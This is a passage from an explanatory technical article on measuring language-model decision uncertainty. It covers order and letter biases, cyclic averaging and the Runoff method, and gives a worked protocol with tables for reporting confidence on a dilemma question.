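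Averaging across wordings can't remove a bias that they all share. Suppose a model would give calling the police a probability of 0.8 based on the content alone, but a bias toward answering "no" lowers this to 0.5 whenever "yes" means calling the police. Averaging more paraphrases with the same meaning of "yes" will still give 0.5. To offset the bias, the set must also include questions in which "no" means calling the police.

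Even with balanced questions, averaging probabilities may not recover the preference. In the earlier example with a strong pull toward the letter A, the content alone gave odds of 4 to 1 for calling the police, and labeling an option A multiplied its odds by 100. The probability of calling the police is then 0.998 under one assignment of letters and 0.038 under the other, for an average of 0.52. The geometric mean of the odds, √(400 × 0.04) = 4, recovers the original 0.8. This is the better estimate of the preference if the bias multiplies the odds, while 0.52 correctly predicts how often the model will choose to call the police when the letters are assigned at random. The geometric mean should be calculated from the model's probabilities, because the share of answers in a small sample is often 0 or 1, which gives odds of zero or infinity.

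### Repairing order effects

It is easy to ask a two-option question in both orders, but 20 options can be arranged in more than two quintillion orders. The order also matters more with 20 options. *Consider, Then Choose* found that, on a set of bank customers' requests, shuffling the options changed Qwen3-8B's answer 4.7% of the time with two options and 17.0% of the time with 20.

The growth seems to come from uncertainty, which is more common with longer lists. The experiment also asked a separate yes/no question about each option, so order could not affect those answers. Shuffling the options changed more than a third of the Choice answers when the yes/no answers gave the top option less than 80% of the probability, and 7% when they gave it at least 99.9%.

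The ordinary Choice answers did not show this difference. Their average top probability stayed between 93% and 99.5%, even for groups of questions where shuffling often changed the answer. Low probability was a good warning sign for the typed models on tables, but reviewing only answers with a probability below 90% would miss many unstable answers here.

A common correction is *cyclic averaging*, which repeatedly moves the first option to the end of the list and averages each option's log-probability over the resulting orders. Each option then appears once in every position. For three options A, B and C, the rotations are ABC, BCA and CAB. If the list had started as ACB, they would be ACB, CBA and BAC, none of which are in the first set. The average can therefore still depend on the original order.

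For Qwen3-8B with 20 options, cyclic averaging reduced the share of changed answers on the bank requests from 17.0% to 10.3%. On MMLU-Pro, a set of hard exam questions with up to ten options, the share fell from 44.4% to 24.7%. Answers depend on an option's neighbors as well as its position. When the three leading candidates stayed in place and only the others were shuffled, 15% of Qwen3-8B's answers still changed.

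*Runoff*, the paper's proposed method, first uses the separate yes/no questions to select at least three options, and more if needed to cover 99% of the probability. It ranks them by their yes/no scores and then compares them by cyclic averaging. Neither step depends on the original order, so shuffling the options can't change the answer unless the model responds differently to identical requests.

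| Model | Method | Average accuracy | Answers changed by shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | One order | 63.5% | 22.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | Cyclic averaging | 66.8% | 11.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | Runoff | 65.8% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 12B | One order | 73.0% | 14.4% |
| Gemma 4 12B | Cyclic averaging | 73.8% | 7.1% |
| Gemma 4 12B | Runoff | 72.2% | 0% |

Runoff is less accurate than cyclic averaging, and for Gemma it was slightly less accurate than asking once. One reason is that the first step can discard the right answer, which happened on about 10% of questions for Qwen3-8B. Runoff is faster than cyclic averaging for long lists (77 milliseconds against 308 for the bank requests), but it was slightly slower with three to six options. Shuffling still changed 0.9% of Jev's answers because its yes/no probabilities vary between identical requests.

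Runoff also doesn't address a preference for certain option names. *Consider, Then Choose* evaluated Runoff's accuracy and stability, but not whether its probabilities were right. Those probabilities combine answers from yes/no questions and Choices, two formats that can have different errors.

### A worked protocol

The shoplifter dilemma illustrates how to measure and report uncertainty. The first step is to ask for the decision in six forms: the A/B question in both orders, the Compare question with each action named first, and the rank question with its three actions listed in one order and then in reverse. Each answer should come from a new conversation, with the same temperature and reasoning setting throughout.

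If the model returns option probabilities without reasoning first, one run per form is often enough. Many models don't allow this. According to *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026), Claude models provide no token probabilities, and GPT models provide them only with reasoning turned off. For such models, collecting 30 answers per form is reasonable. The standard error of each probability is then at most 0.09, compared with 0.22 for five answers. Refusals should count as a separate outcome, and a second model can classify free-text answers.

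Suppose the 180 answers come out as follows. An answer to the rank question counts as favoring the police if it places calling them above stopping the boy.

| Form | Answers favoring the police | Probability | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A/B, police first | 27 of 30 | 0.90 | 0.47 bits |
| A/B, police second | 21 of 30 | 0.70 | 0.88 bits |
| Compare, police named first | 12 of 30 | 0.40 | 0.97 bits |
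| Compare, police named second | 24 of 30 | 0.80 | 0.72 bits |
| Rank, police printed first | 24 of 30 | 0.80 | 0.72 bits |
| Rank, police printed last | 21 of 30 | 0.70 | 0.88 bits |

The average probability is 0.72, which gives a pooled entropy of 0.86 bits. The average within-format entropy is 0.77 bits, so the format disagreement is 0.09 bits. The small-sample formula gives an expected disagreement of about 0.02 bits from chance alone, so most of the 0.09 bits is probably due to real differences between formats.

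The same calculation can show where the disagreement comes from. Combining the two forms of each question type gives probabilities of 0.80 for A/B, 0.60 for Compare and 0.75 for rank. Differences between the three types account for 0.03 bits of the disagreement, and differences between the two forms of the same type account for the remaining 0.06 bits. Someone who asked only "A/B, police first" and "Compare, police named first" would get 0.90 and 0.40, and would wrongly attribute most of the gap to question type.

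The Compare question has the largest difference, 0.40, which suggests a bias toward "no" or toward the action named second. The 0.20 difference between the A/B forms has a standard error of 0.10, so more samples are needed to draw a conclusion from it.

A published confidence score should come with enough information to reveal these differences:

| What to publish | Value in the example |
|---|---|
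| Decision and average probability | Call the police, 0.72 |
| Lowest and highest probability in any form | 0.40 and 0.90 |
| Average within-format entropy | 0.77 bits |
| Format disagreement, and the amount expected by chance | 0.09 bits, 0.02 bits |
| Forms with a different top answer | 1 of 6 |
| Refusals and unreadable answers | 0 of 180 |
| Setup | Model version, date, full prompts, temperature, reasoning setting, samples per form and weights |

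*Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes a single robustness score, which is 1 minus the standard deviation of the confidence across the prompts that lead to the same answer. In the example, this leaves out the Compare form, with its probability of 0.40, and the score is still high at 0.93. A method that reports the same confidence for every question would score a perfect 1. The robustness score is therefore useful only alongside the number of forms in which the answer changed and a measure of accuracy.

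A developer with labeled cases should use some to set the threshold or fit a temperature and the rest to test the result, all in the exact format the product will use. When separate yes/no questions cover exclusive options, scores that add up to far more or less than one are another warning. Zhou and colleagues recommend measuring again whenever the model version or the run changes. d1-ultra was the system whose more accurate format changed between runs, and 6.5% of its threshold decisions changed too.

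Asking every question 180 times would be too expensive in most products. A cheaper routine is to ask each question once, re-ask the quarter with the lowest confidence in another format, and send any conflicting answers to a person. The developer should also re-ask a random sample of the confidently answered questions with the options reversed, since high confidence did not rule out order effects in GPT-6 Luna Decisions.
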